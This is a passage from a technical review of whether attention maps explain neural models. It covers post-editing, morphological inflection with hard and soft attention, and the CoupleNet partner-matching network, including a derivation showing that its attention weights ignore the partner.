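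In the dual-attention map for this sentence, attention to the source mostly stays at the end of the sentence and moves when the missing word is needed. Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz call this a "parking" position, but the weight may be on a summary of the sentence, as with the full stops in Kiyono and colleagues' headline maps. Libovický and Helcl gave the decoder an explicit parking position, a sentinel that takes a share of the softmax when the decoder relies on its own state. It made no significant difference to their post-editing scores, but it could make a map easier to read.

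A hard-attention map has no such ambiguity about weights, because one position receives all the weight. But the map follows the diagonal by design, so its orderliness is not evidence that the model learned which words correspond. As in the 2014 translation model, information can also bypass attention through the decoder's first state. Both kinds of model compute this state from the average of the encoder's hidden states, and dual models use the averages for both inputs.

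### The words already written

The corrected words that a post-editor has already produced also influence its next word, as in the "ladies and gentlemen" example from translation. The shares from Jauregi Unanue and colleagues don't include this influence.

Voita and colleagues calculated the shares of the source and the earlier output by passing the predicted word's score backwards through the network. Each layer divides the score among its inputs without changing the total. They compared only sentence pairs with the same source length and the same output length, for example 20 source tokens and 23 output tokens, because they considered other comparisons unreliable. This restriction avoids the problem with the 0.6 threshold.

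They also gave the model the beginning of an unrelated translation as if the model had written it. The source's share then fell sharply at every position, even when the false beginning was only one token long. Models trained on more data relied more on the source. Both results are from translation models, and a post-editor may behave differently because it has a draft to copy.

In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) estimated how much each source token and each earlier output token contributes to a single prediction. Their method, ALTI+, writes the output of an attention layer as a sum of vectors, one for each input, and treats inputs whose vectors are closer to the sum as contributing more. It then multiplies the contributions through the layers. In a German–English model, predictions drew more on the words already written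 when more attention went to the source's end-of-sentence token. This supports Ferrando and Costa-jussà's earlier view that attention to this token regulates how much the source matters.

To check the method on a known failure, Ferrando and colleagues inserted an unknown token into the output so far and selected the cases where the model then produced text unrelated to the source. The method measured a smaller contribution from the source in these cases, as it should have. It doesn't cover the layer that chooses among words, so it can't explain why the model chose one word over another.

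In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) applied a related method to language models that received five example translations before the sentence to translate. In one failure, the model copied the first example's translation word for word. The sentence to translate contributed only about a quarter as much as the source side of that example. A low source contribution can help detect a bad translation, although the printed cases don't show how reliably.

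### Language models as post-editors

Language models now post-edit from instructions, with the source and the draft translation in a single prompt. In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that three professional translators ranked GPT-4o-mini's English–Korean corrections at least as high as human ones. But adding the full document to the prompt brought no significant improvement, so the presence of text in a prompt is little evidence that the model uses it.

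The most direct recent evidence on the role of the source text comes from literary translation. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 revise its own translations and scored the changes with an automatic judge. Asking the model to improve the translation in general raised fluency by 2.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.2. Asking it to rewrite the text as a monolingual task raised fluency by 2.0 but lowered accuracy by 3.8. The source text therefore seems to help preserve meaning but contribute little to the gain in fluency. However, Tan and colleagues describe the second condition as removing the source while also reporting that all their prompts contained the same input, so the instruction itself may explain the loss of accuracy.

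They then measured the probability the model assigned to each version. After four rounds of sentence-by-sentence revision, the average log-probability per token had risen by 0.057 without the source but fallen by 0.175 given the source. By the model's estimate, the revisions made the text more natural but less likely as a translation. The model's earlier confidence in its words was no better than chance at predicting which ones it would change. Low confidence isn't the same as error, but this result doesn't support the idea that the model finds weak spots and repairs them.

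Language models can also edit far too much or too little. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), they rewrote 87% to 99% of the segments in human drafts, while human post-editors changed 52.2%. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English–Sinhala corrections. It copied the machine translation unchanged in 71.5% of 200 sampled literary sentences that all needed edits. An attention map that follows the draft word by word, as in Jauregi Unanue and colleagues' third case, would look equally orderly for those sentences.

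## Morphological inflection

Morphological inflection is the task of producing a particular form of a word from its dictionary form and a list of grammatical features. Given the German adjective "hart" ("hard") and features such as masculine and superlative, a model should produce "härtestem". The model copies most of the letters in a word, much as a post-editing model copies most of the words in its draft. Networks for this task treat each word as a sequence of letters, so their attention maps pair letters of one word with letters of another.

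These pairings are mostly monotonic, meaning they run from left to right without going back. Many languages inflect a word by adding letters to a stem or changing a letter inside it, and the rest of the stem keeps its order. *Hard Non-Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction* (Wu, Shapiro and Cotterell, 2018) gives an exception from the Micronesian language Pingelapese, where "mejr" becomes "mejmejr" and the second "mej" has to come from letters already used.

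### A pointer that only moves forward

In *Morphological Inflection Generation with Hard Monotonic Attention*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2016) built the left-to-right order into the model. An LSTM encoder reads the input word in both directions and produces a vector for each letter. A pointer starts on the first letter. At each step, the decoder, another LSTM, receives the vector under the pointer, $x_a$, a vector $f$ for the grammatical features, and a vector $s_{i-1}$ for its own previous action:

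$$z_i = [x_a;\, f;\, s_{i-1}] \qquad\qquad p(s_i = c) = \mathrm{softmax}_c\big(W\,\mathrm{LSTM}(z_1, \dots, z_i) + b\big)$$

The possible actions $c$ are the letters of the output alphabet and one extra symbol, "step", of the same kind that the hard-attention post-editors in the previous section use. The model takes the most probable action. If that is a letter, the model writes it and the pointer stays in place. If it is "step", the model writes nothing and the pointer moves to the next input letter. All the weight is on one input letter at a time, so the attention map is a staircase of fully marked cells.

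### From an alignment to a list of actions

To train this model, Aharoni and Goldberg needed the correct actions for every pair of words. They first ran a separate alignment program, which favours letter pairs that it has often matched elsewhere in the data. The program can pair an input letter with an output letter, mark an input letter as deleted, or mark an output letter as inserted. A short algorithm then goes through the result from left to right:

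1. If the input letter is deleted, add a step.
2. Otherwise, add the output letter, followed by a step unless the next item is an insertion.

One of their datasets turns German past-tense forms into present subjunctives, such as "legte" ("laid") into "lege". Here the "t" disappears:

| Alignment | l–l | e–e | g–g | t deleted | e–e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | l, step | e, step | g, step | step | e, step |

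The two steps in a row carry the pointer past the "t" without writing anything. When "flog" ("flew") becomes "fliege", one letter turns into two and the word gains an ending:

| Alignment | f–f | l–l | o–i | e inserted | g–g | e inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | f, step | l, step | i | e, step | g | e, step |

The exception in the second rule keeps the pointer on "o" while the model writes "ie", and on "g" while it writes the final "e" if the aligner treats that "e" as an insertion. The ending comes from the grammatical features, and nothing in "flog" corresponds to it. The map still marks "g" because the pointer has to be at some position, just as softmax weights have to add up to 1.

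### Imposed order and learned order

The decoder learns to reproduce these lists. After training it chooses its own actions, so it can make mistakes. But as with the hard-attention post-editors, the tidy order is mostly imposed, here by the aligner and a pointer that can't move backward.

Aharoni and Goldberg also trained a soft-attention model, which received no alignments and could spread its weight over any letters in any order. Its attention was nearly monotonic too on the German examples they printed. This result is the more informative of the two because the design did not require it.

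The two maps disagreed on "fliege". A linguist would expect both letters of "ie" to come from "o", and the hard model produced this pairing because it had learned it from the aligner. The soft model put its weight on "o" when it generated "i", but on "g" when it generated "eg". This isn't necessarily a fault, since the encoder's vector for "g" also carries information about the "o" beside it.

The printed examples don't show how often soft attention moves through the input in order. Wu, Shapiro and Cotterell measured this for a related task, converting English spellings into pronunciations. They drew a line between an input symbol and an output symbol whenever the attention weight was above 0.1, then checked whether any lines crossed. With soft attention, lines crossed in only 320 of 113,438 words from the larger of two dictionaries.

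Soft attention jumps backwards when the task requires it. Nelson, Dolatian and colleagues (2020), in *Probing RNN Encoder-Decoder Generalization of Subregular Functions using Reduplication*, trained recurrent networks to repeat the start of made-up words, turning "pat" into "papat". In the attention map, the weight moves from "p" to "a", back to "p" and then forward through the whole word. The near-diagonal maps for German therefore probably reflect the task rather than a general tendency of soft attention to move forward.

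A model with a forward-only pointer could also write "papat". If the aligner treated the second "pa" as inserted, the actions would be p, step, a, p, a, step, t, step. The output would be correct, but the map would place the second "p" under "a", so readers couldn't see that it is a copy of the first letter.

### How the soft model keeps its place

The word "legte" contains two "e"s. The hard attention model can distinguish them by how far its pointer has moved, but soft attention computes each letter's score from the decoder's state and that letter's vector, so it can attend to the right "e" only if the two have different vectors.

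Aharoni and Goldberg looked for this information in the encoders. They took 500 random letters from German words, each in its context, and collected the vector of 200 numbers that each encoder produced for each letter. They then plotted each model's vectors in two dimensions using singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They coloured the points first by letter and then by position in the word.

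In both models, vectors for the same letter tended to cluster, and the hard model's clusters were more clearly separated. The soft model's points were ordered almost perfectly by letter position along the horizontal axis, and the hard model's points showed this pattern more weakly. Aharoni and Goldberg suggest that soft attention encourages the encoder to store position, while the hard model can get position from the step actions.

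This is a plausible account of how a network without a pointer moves through the letters in order. It also means that a soft weight on a letter may partly reflect the letter's position, whichever letter it is. However, the plots only show that the vectors contain position information. Removing the direction that encodes position and checking whether attention still moves in order would show whether the soft model uses that information.

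### Where each mechanism does better

Aharoni and Goldberg compared the two kinds of attention on three collections of data. Each score is the percentage of words that a group of five networks got exactly right by majority vote:

| Data | Training examples | Soft attention | Hard attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CELEX, German | 500 per type of inflection | 87.00 | 89.44 |
| Wiktionary, five languages | up to 360,000 per language | 95.70 | 96.55 |
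| SIGMORPHON 2016, ten languages | about 12,800 per language | 96.34 | 95.61 |

On the small German dataset, both models learned the training words about equally well, but the hard model did better on new words. This fits the idea that a network with a built-in order doesn't have to learn it from a few hundred examples. The hard model also learned from the aligner's output, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a fixed order from that of ready-made pairings.

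Hard attention outperformed soft attention in only three of the ten languages, Russian, German and Spanish, and by less than 0.1 points in each. Aharoni and Goldberg point out that these three languages mainly add endings and change letters within the stem. They attribute soft attention's lead in the other languages to processes that link distant letters, such as vowel harmony, where the vowels of an ending must match those of the stem. Soft attention's largest leads were in Navajo (2.40 points), which has consonant harmony, and in Turkish (1.38) and Finnish (1.08), which have vowel harmony.

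Other results in the same paper fit this explanation less well. Soft attention led by 0.76 points in both Hungarian, which has vowel harmony, and Georgian, which is listed as adding material on both sides of the stem. On the Wiktionary data, hard attention did better in Finnish, by 2.59 points for nouns and adjectives and 0.33 for verbs, although Finnish also has vowel harmony. Harmony may contribute to the differences, but it can't fully explain them.

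### One vector is not one letter

A hard-attention map is more faithful than a soft one in the narrow sense that it shows exactly which letter's vector the decoder reads at each step. Every other letter's vector has zero weight, whereas soft attention usually gives the other letters small weights whose combined effect is hard to judge.

The map is much less reliable as a record of which letters the output depends on. As in the 2014 translation model, each vector can carry information about the whole input, so the vector for the "l" of "legte" may also reflect the other four letters. Aharoni and Goldberg present this as a strength because it lets the model take distant letters into account. The decoder's LSTM also keeps a memory of every vector it has read. The map also omits the grammatical features, which reach the decoder at every step and largely determine an ending such as the "-estem"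 of "härtestem".

Different pointer paths can also spell the same word, so a correct output doesn't confirm the path in the map. The model could write all of "lege" while pointing at the "l" and only then move on. Aharoni and Goldberg acknowledge that their model searches for the best sequence of actions rather than the best word, because adding up all the sequences that produce a word would be difficult to compute.

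The contents of a vector can matter as much as where the attention falls. In *Do RNN States Encode Abstract Phonological Processes?*, Silfverberg, Tyers and colleagues (2021) studied Finnish consonant gradation, in which the consonants "p", "t" and "k" weaken or strengthen when a word changes form. The genitive of "laukku" ("bag") is "laukun", with one "k" fewer, but the genitive of "lauseke" ("phrase") is "lausekkeen", with one more. They trained ten recurrent networks with soft attention to form genitives. In one network, one of the 500 numbers in the encoder's vector for the consonant was usually positive when the consonant would weaken and negative when it would strengthen. An attention map that marked the "k" in both words would not show this difference.

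They then multiplied a few such numbers by factors as extreme as −25 and passed the altered vectors to the decoder. In the most responsive network, more than half of the outputs then lacked gradation, an error that would produce "luukkun" instead of "luukun". In another network about 7% did, and in a third the changes had almost no effect. Changing five randomly chosen numbers did very little. The experiment is good evidence that these networks use information stored at the consonant, although the extreme factors also produced more nonsense words and may have changed the attention weights.

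### The same weights for different endings

In *Interpretability for Morphological Inflection* (2021), Ruzsics, Sozinova and colleagues argue that individual attention maps reveal little about how a network inflects words. They discuss a map for the Italian verb "scolorire" ("discolour") from an earlier model with separate attention to letters and grammatical features. The model copies "scolori" from the verb and relies mainly on the features for the remaining letters of "scoloriscono" ("they discolour"). The map doesn't show why the model produced this ending instead of the "-ono" that other verbs take.

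To look beyond chosen examples, they wrote a program that finds the largest weight for each output letter and groups words with the same pattern. For one Finnish imperative, the program found the ending "-koot" in some words and "-kööt" in others, as vowel harmony requires. In both groups, the "k" came mainly from the feature for third person, the "oo" or "öö" from the feature for imperative, and the "t" from the feature for plural. The strongest weights were the same for two different endings, much as ESIM's maps were nearly identical for three different labels. The information needed to choose between "oo" and "öö" must have come from somewhere else.

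Ruzsics and colleagues added a second attention component that divides the dictionary form into chunks and computes one set of weights over them before the model produces any output. For words that take the ending "-koot", the weight often fell on final chunks such as "aa" and "ua", and for words that take "-kööt", it often fell on "ää" and "ä". These chunks are reasonable clues to the right vowel. Accuracy on Finnish rose from 93.8% to 94.4%.

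In the equations, this component influences the output only through a gate that sets the balance between two candidate states, one based on the letters and one on the features. It doesn't pass its information about "aa" or "ää" directly to the layer that chooses letters. The decoder also has other sources for this information, including the stem vowels it has just written. The new weights therefore show a clue that was available to the model, but it is uncertain how much the choice of vowel depended on them.

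### Hard attention without an aligner

Wu, Shapiro and Cotterell removed both the aligner and the one-way pointer. In their model, each output letter comes from a single input letter, which can be anywhere in the word. The difference from soft attention is small. If $d_i$ is the decoder's state and $h_j$ the vector for input letter $j$, the two models compute

$$\text{soft: } p\Big(y_i \,\Big|\, d_i, \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{hard: } \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\; p(y_i \mid d_i, h_j)$$

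Soft attention averages the vectors and makes one prediction from the result. Hard attention makes a separate prediction from each vector and averages the predictions. Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the probability that output letter $i$ comes from input letter $j$.

Training takes every possible alignment into account. For "legte" and "lege", each of the four output letters could come from any of the five input letters, which gives $5^4 = 625$ alignments. Because each choice is independent of the earlier ones, the model can instead add up five terms for each output letter, or 20 in all.

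This independence also helps anyone reading the map. It requires the decoder's state to depend on the letters written so far but not on the vectors used to write them, which removes one of the bypass paths in Aharoni and Goldberg's model. But each $h_j$ still comes from an encoder that reads the whole word in both directions.

The formula can also be used to calculate each input position's contribution to the probability of a letter, which can differ from its weight. Suppose two positions have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the correct letter has a probability of 0.1 given the first and 0.9 given the second. The contributions are 0.06 and 0.36, so the position with the smaller weight supplies 86% of the total. Wu and colleagues plotted the weights. They compared a soft and a hard map for one Finnish word and found the hard one easier to interpret, with a clearer boundary between parts of the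 word.

In Wu and colleagues' larger networks, hard attention got 93.6% of inflected forms right on average across 51 languages, compared with 92.2% for soft attention and 92.8% for Aharoni and Goldberg's model. It seems odd that a model free to attend to letters out of order should do better on a task that rarely requires it. Wu and colleagues suspected that Aharoni and Goldberg's model did worse because its design doesn't allow several letters to be paired with one.

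Wu and Cotterell (2019), in *Exact Hard Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, tested a version that restores the fixed order but still learns the pairings. It sets the probability of any backward move to zero and rescales the rest. Each choice now depends on the previous one, so training has to add up pairs of neighbouring choices, which takes longer. Three of their models have the same number of trained parameters:

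| Attention | Backward moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | Allowed | 92.9% |
| Hard | Allowed | 93.8% |
| Hard and monotonic | Impossible | 94.4% |

The fixed order helped once the network could learn its own alignment. Wu and Cotterell conclude that earlier monotonic models did worse because they couldn't recover from an aligner's mistakes. Their monotonic model still imposes left-to-right order, but it learns which letters to pair, so a map of its pairings is more informative than Aharoni and Goldberg's map.

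### Transformers without a fixed order

The next improvement in accuracy came from a model with no such constraint. *Applying the Transformer to Character-level Transduction* (Wu, Cotterell and Hulden, 2020) reports that a small transformer with four attention heads per layer reached 95.59%, against 94.81% for the monotonic model under the same evaluation. Earlier transformers had done poorly, largely because their training batches were too small. The new one overtook the recurrent model only with batches of at least 128 words. The paper leaves open how to impose a left-to-right order on many heads at once.

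Rios, Amrhein and colleagues (2021), in *On Biasing Transformer Attention Towards Monotonicity*, found a way to encourage such an order without changing the attention mechanism. For each output letter, they calculate the average position of the attention:

$$\bar{a}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, j$$

During training, they penalize the network when this average moves backwards from one output letter to the next or fails to advance by a chosen margin. The same quantity measures how monotonic a model is, but only roughly, since equal weights on the first and fifth letters average to position 3 even though the third letter gets no weight.

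Without the penalty, 65.5% of steps were monotonic in a recurrent network and 58.1% in a transformer, averaged over 51 languages. These figures are much lower than the orderly published attention maps suggest. One likely reason is that the input also contains grammatical features, which Rios and colleagues leave out of the measure. When attention moves to a feature to produce an ending, the little weight left on the letters may fall on any of them.

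The penalty made attention far more orderly but didn't make the models better at inflection:

| Model | Training words per language | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | about 10,000 | 94.97% | 94.63% |
| Transformer | about 10,000 | 95.05% | 94.98% |
| Recurrent | 1,000 | 78.15% | 74.11% |
| Transformer | 1,000 | 81.33% | 81.02% |

The recurrent network lost four points on the smaller datasets, where Aharoni and Goldberg's results suggest that a left-to-right order should help most. Their model's advantage on small data may therefore have depended more on the aligner's pairings or the explicit step action than on the order itself. With 1,000 words per language, the transformer did slightly better (81.67%) when Rios and colleagues applied the penalty to only one head in each layer, which left the other heads unconstrained.

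In one setting, the penalty applied only when attention moved backwards, so attention did not have to advance. The transformers trained on inflection then attended to the same input position at every step. Their attention was perfectly monotonic by this measure because it never moved backwards, but it no longer paired letters in the input word with letters in the output word.

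## Matching users on social media

Tay, Luu and Hui (2018), in *CoupleNet*, trained a network to identify a Twitter user's romantic partner from the two people's tweets. The network gives each whole tweet an attention weight and outputs a single score for the pair. The paper lists the tweets with the largest weights as explanations of the match. A linguist can check whether "zone" belongs with "Area", but there is no similar check for which of two people's tweets belong together.

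### Couples found through heart emojis

Tay and colleagues inferred which Twitter users were couples from their affectionate public tweets. Over about two days, they collected 10 million tweets with heart and love emojis, looking for messages such as "good night baby love you" addressed to another user. Many of these tweets were about relatives, songs or pop stars, so the researchers dropped tweets that contained words such as "bro", "mum", "song" and "follow", mentioned more than one person, or involved anyone with more than 5,000 followers. About 12,000 tweets remained, and the final dataset has 4,645 couples.

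The researchers downloaded the latest 200 tweets from each of the 9,290 people. To remove obvious clues about which users were couples, they deleted tweets with heart emojis or affectionate words and replaced every username with the same placeholder. A tenth of the couples, about 464, served as the test set.

The CoupleNet paper describes no human check of the couples. An earlier study with a similar method, Garimella, Weber and Dal Cin's *From "I love you babe" to "leave me alone"* (2014), searched Twitter profiles for another user's name near words such as "boyfriend" or "taken", then asked three people to judge each pair. All three agreed in only 66% of cases. Choi, Budak and colleagues (2021), in *More than Meets the Tie*, studied 9.6 million pairs of Twitter users and found that fans writing to celebrities use "I" and "you" much as romantic partners do. The limit of 5,000 followers removes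 famous accounts from CoupleNet's data, but it doesn't remove admirers of less popular accounts or affectionate friends.

### From words to tweets to people

CoupleNet processes each tweet separately with a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and keeps only the first ten tokens. Word-level attention then combines the hidden states $h_k$ into one vector $t$ for the tweet:

$$a_k = \mathrm{softmax}_k\big(w^\top \tanh(W h_k)\big) \qquad\qquad t = \sum_k a_k h_k$$

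The next step, which Tay and colleagues call coupled attention, scores every tweet $t_i$ of one user against every tweet $t'_j$ of the other. With 200 tweets each, this makes a grid of 40,000 scores, similar in layout to ABCNN's phrase grids. A tweet's importance is its highest score against any of the other user's tweets, and a softmax turns these maxima into weights:

$$s_{ij} = w_c^\top [t_i;\, t'_j] + b \qquad \alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(\max_j s_{ij}\big) \qquad u = \sum_i \alpha_i t_i$$

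The same procedure gives the other user weights $\beta_j$ and a vector $u'$. The match score is the cosine similarity of $u$ and $u'$. In training, the network receives a user, the user's partner and a third person, and the loss function penalizes it unless the partner's score exceeds the third person's by a set margin.

This design gives information fewer ways to bypass attention than most of the earlier models do. Each tweet is encoded separately, so its vector contains nothing from other tweets. The match score depends only on the two weighted sums, whereas Rocktäschel and colleagues' classifier also receives a hidden state directly. A tweet with zero weight can therefore affect the score only through the weights of other tweets.

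### What the two kinds of attention add

For each test case, Tay and colleagues ranked the true partner against 100 sampled users. The partner came in the top ten 64.1% of the time, compared with about 9.9% for random ordering, and came first 25% of the time, compared with about 1%. Results improved as they gave the network more tweets per user, with smaller gains at higher numbers. They also tested versions with parts removed or replaced:

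| Version | Partner in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Full CoupleNet | 64.1% |
| Without coupled attention | 61.6% |
| Without word-level attention | 60.2% |
| Without either | 50.2% |
| Trained on single pairs instead of comparisons | 36.1% |
| Trained layer instead of cosine similarity | 33.8% |

Removing coupled attention lowers the score by 2.5 percentage points, or about 12 of the 464 test couples. Tay and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of that difference may be due to chance. Removing both kinds of attention lowers the score by 13.9 points, more than twice the 6.4 points lost in total when each is removed separately. Each kind can apparently compensate in part for the loss of the other, perhaps because both let the network give less weight to uninformative text. The 2.5 points may therefore understate how much the full network relies on coupled attention. The two largest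 losses come from changes unrelated to attention.

### Three couples

The published attention maps are three tables, each listing the top three or five tweets from each member of a couple. In the first, both people appear to be fans of the Korean pop group BTS. One user apologizes to two of the group's members in their top tweet and mentions "bts memes" in another, and the partner's top tweet includes the group's name. Tay and colleagues infer that the network matched the two because of this shared interest. They say they can't explain why "thank you!" and a tweet about supporting one's family also ranked highly.

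The second table shows tweets about school. One user's list includes "homecoming!" and "so pumped for senior homecoming", and the partner's starts with "high school reception was a blast". Tay and colleagues conclude that these tweets were the most important for the prediction and that the network inferred the users' age group from their words. They add that the network recommends high school students to one another more often, but give no figures.

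In the third table, one user writes about fluffy socks and wanting to be treated like a princess, and the other writes about a failed diet and feeling sick. Their tweets share no obvious topic, yet the network ranked the true partner first. Tay and colleagues take this as a sign that the network uses hidden patterns such as emotion or personality, beyond matching keywords.

Visible matches thus count as evidence that the network finds shared interests, and their absence counts as evidence that it finds something deeper, so no list of tweets could have counted against the network. A simpler explanation for the third couple is that the match came from some of the 390 tweets that the table leaves out, which might name the same town or share the same slang.

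The tables also give the tweets' ranks but not their weights. A top-ranked tweet could have a weight of 0.9, or of 0.006, which is just above the 0.005 each tweet would have if all 200 were weighted equally. Each user's tweets are ranked separately, so the network did not necessarily pair tweets that share a row. Readers have to supply the connection themselves and can often find more than one. In the BTS example, one user's top tweet and the partner's second are both apologies.

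Tay and colleagues recommend using the output "only" as a reference, because some people's tweets may contain nothing interpretable and because relationships are hard for humans to explain too. They suggest that social scientists or linguists could use the rankings to decide which of a person's many tweets to examine first.

### The partner drops out of the weights

The scoring formula gives another reason for caution, which Tay and colleagues don't mention. A few lines of algebra show that, with the formula as printed, coupled attention can't adjust to each candidate the network scores, although they describe it as doing so.

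The trained vector $w_c$ multiplies two tweet vectors joined end to end. Its first half, $w_1$, multiplies only the first user's tweet, and its second half, $w_2$, multiplies only the partner's. The score is therefore a sum of one term for each tweet:

$$s_{ij} = p_i + q_j + b \qquad\text{with}\qquad p_i = w_1^\top t_i, \quad q_j = w_2^\top t'_j$$

For any tweet of the first user, the best-scoring tweet of the partner is simply the one with the largest $q_j$. The maximum adds the same constant to every tweet's score, and the softmax cancels it because only differences between scores matter:

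$$\max_j s_{ij} = p_i + \big(\max_j q_j + b\big) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(p_i)}{\sum_k \exp(p_k)}$$

Suppose a user has two tweets with terms of 3 and 1, and $b$ is 0. Two very different partners lead to the same weights:

| | Partner with terms 5 and 2 | Partner with terms 0 and −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the first tweet | 8 and 5 | 3 and −1 |
| Scores for the second tweet | 6 and 3 | 1 and −3 |
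| Maxima | 8 and 6 | 3 and 1 |
| Weights | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.88 and 0.12 |

The BTS fan's list would therefore be the same even if the candidate had no interest in pop music. As printed, the weights can't show why these two people match, because they contain no information about the other person. The 2.5 points that coupled attention adds would then come from weighting some of a user's tweets more than others, not from comparing the two users.

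The tables can still look sensible. Training rewards weights that help tell partners from strangers, so the network could learn to favour tweets about bands or schools for every user. When both members of a couple have such tweets, the two lists will seem to have been chosen to match each other.

The partner does affect the match score, through the cosine similarity, and that score can be divided exactly among pairs of tweets:

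$$\cos(u, u') = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\alpha_i\, \beta_j\; t_i^\top t'_j}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert u' \rVert}$$

A grid of these terms would come closer to explaining a match than the published lists do. Two BTS tweets with similar vectors might contribute a lot to the match, but two tweets with perpendicular vectors would contribute nothing, even if their weights were large. The division treats the lengths of $u$ and $u'$ as fixed, so it wouldn't exactly predict the effect of deleting a tweet.

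### What a non-linear step would change

*How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2021) proved a closely related result for neural networks that process linked items, such as the members of a social network. The standard version of these neural networks also scores two joined vectors, but then passes the result through a function that always rises with its input. Every item therefore ranks its neighbours in the same order, and only the sharpness of the weights can differ.

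The same would hold for CoupleNet if its code applied such a function to the finished score. With tanh, the user's tweets in the worked example would have weights of about 0.50 and 0.50 for the first partner and 0.56 and 0.44 for the second. The order of the tweets would never reverse. A function that both rises and falls removes this limit, as *KAA* (2025) shows with the absolute value.

To remedy this, Brody and colleagues put the non-linear step before the last layer of the scoring network. They tested the change on an artificial task in which the network had to find, for each item, the value of another item with the same letter. The standard network with a single attention head couldn't learn even its training examples, while the modified one reached 100% accuracy on training and test data.

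Tay and colleagues call their scoring component a feed-forward neural network, which often means it has a hidden layer with a non-linear step. If their code has such a layer and the paper leaves it out, the weights could depend on the partner after all. They promise to release only tweet IDs and labels, and the model's code does not seem to be public.

*Reasoning with Sarcasm by Reading In-between* (2018), by the same lead authors, suggests that the printed formula is accurate. It uses the same linear score and the same maximum to compare words within a text, and a footnote reports that adding a non-linearity there may lower performance. It also gives a separate formula for a version with a hidden layer. Anyone with the trained CoupleNet could settle this by pairing one user with several candidates and checking whether the order of the tweets changes.

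### Compatibility or a shared life

Tay and colleagues present the match score as a measure of compatibility, but the labels record only that one person sent another an affectionate tweet. Choi and colleagues describe CoupleNet's task more modestly, as predicting whether two people are in a romantic relationship. Being a couple is different from being compatible, since a couple may be poorly suited and most well-suited pairs never meet.

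Another problem is that some of the tweets date from after the relationship began. Tay and colleagues acknowledge this and say that there is no simple automatic way to find the starting date. The share of such tweets could be large. Garimella and colleagues estimated the length of relationships from the first tweet in which one partner mentioned the other. The average was 35 weeks for couples who broke up during the study and 60 weeks for those who did not. Someone who tweets once a day posts 200 tweets in about 29 weeks, so if CoupleNet's couples were similar, many of the timelines may contain nothing from before the relationship.

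A highlighted tweet may therefore reflect a life the couple already share. Two fans may have liked BTS before they met, or one may have introduced the other to the group. Partners also go to the same events and talk to each other online. In Choi and colleagues' data, romantic partners directed a larger share of their mentions at each other than any other type of pair did. CoupleNet's filters hide the names in such exchanges but leave most of the text, so a question about a concert and its reply could look like tweets from two people with a common interest.

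Garimella and colleagues' method would have allowed a rough correction, keeping only tweets from before the first mention. Even then, a shared school might show how two people met rather than whether they suit each other. It would also be an easy clue when the other 100 candidates are sampled from the whole dataset. Ranking the partner against people from the same school or the same group of fans would be a harder and better test of a claim about compatibility.

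### Tests of attention in other recommenders

Systems that recommend products often use attention in a similar way. *Explainable Recommendation* (2018), a survey, describes several that predict a customer's rating from written reviews and explain the prediction by highlighting the words with the most attention. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) reports that explanations written by a language model received about 39% of its recommender's total attention, and that attention moved towards the negative explanations for items that people disliked. This shift is consistent with the recommender using the explanations, but attention shares alone can't establish that it does. The paper also tests this more directly with ablations that remove or simplify the explanations.

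*How Useful are Reviews for Recommendation?* (Sachdeva and McAuley, 2020) reports the closest published test for text-based recommenders. Sachdeva and McAuley blanked out a growing share of the reviews at random and trained several models on what was left. NARRE, which uses attention to weight reviews by importance, was hardly affected. They suspect that this is because NARRE also learns how generously each customer rates and how well liked each product is, and adds these numbers to its prediction. These numbers can affect the prediction without going through the reviews, so a highlighted review may have had little to do with the predicted rating.

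MPCN, another attention model by Tay, Luu and Hui, has no such terms and got much worse as reviews disappeared, so it evidently needed the text. But it didn't use the text well. When Sachdeva and McAuley kept every customer and product, MPCN's errors on all six Amazon datasets were larger than those of a baseline that used only the average tendencies of customers and products. CoupleNet, like MPCN, uses only the text. However, Sachdeva and McAuley removed reviews at random, so their experiment shows whether a model needs reviews at all, not whether it relies most on the ones it highlights.

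Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, did test the highlighted items, but in viewing histories rather than text. They sorted the items in each history by importance, blanked out about 5% of them at a time and recorded the predicted probability of the correct answer. They measured this probability with a second network trained with blanks, so that the blanks themselves would not distort the predictions. They then calculated the correlation between importance and probability, which is ideally −1 because removing more important items should lower the probability more.

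Raw attention scored −0.944 for one transformer on film ratings but +0.930 for another on short videos, where removing the items with the most attention did the least harm. Multiplying attention by gradients gave scores below −0.9 for two of the three transformers on both film ratings and short videos. For the third, the score weakened to −0.308 on histories of 1,000 videos, where attention is spread almost evenly. These scores come from measurements on the second network, which has the same design as the one that supplied the attention weights but may depend on somewhat different items.

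*Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2025) calls the faithfulness of explanations "critically underexplored" in recommender systems, and nobody seems to have tested it for CoupleNet. One could test this by deleting a couple's highlighted tweets, ranking the 101 candidates again, and comparing the partner's new rank with the rank after deleting the same number of tweets at random.

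## Attention maps in transformers

Most of the networks described so far compute one attention map for each input, or a few. A transformer computes a separate map for every head in every layer. BERT-base, a closely studied transformer from 2018, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for one sentence. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers of 128 heads, so it produces 16,128. Anyone who prints a single map must choose it from all of these, and no single map shows how the network combines them.

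### Queries, keys and values

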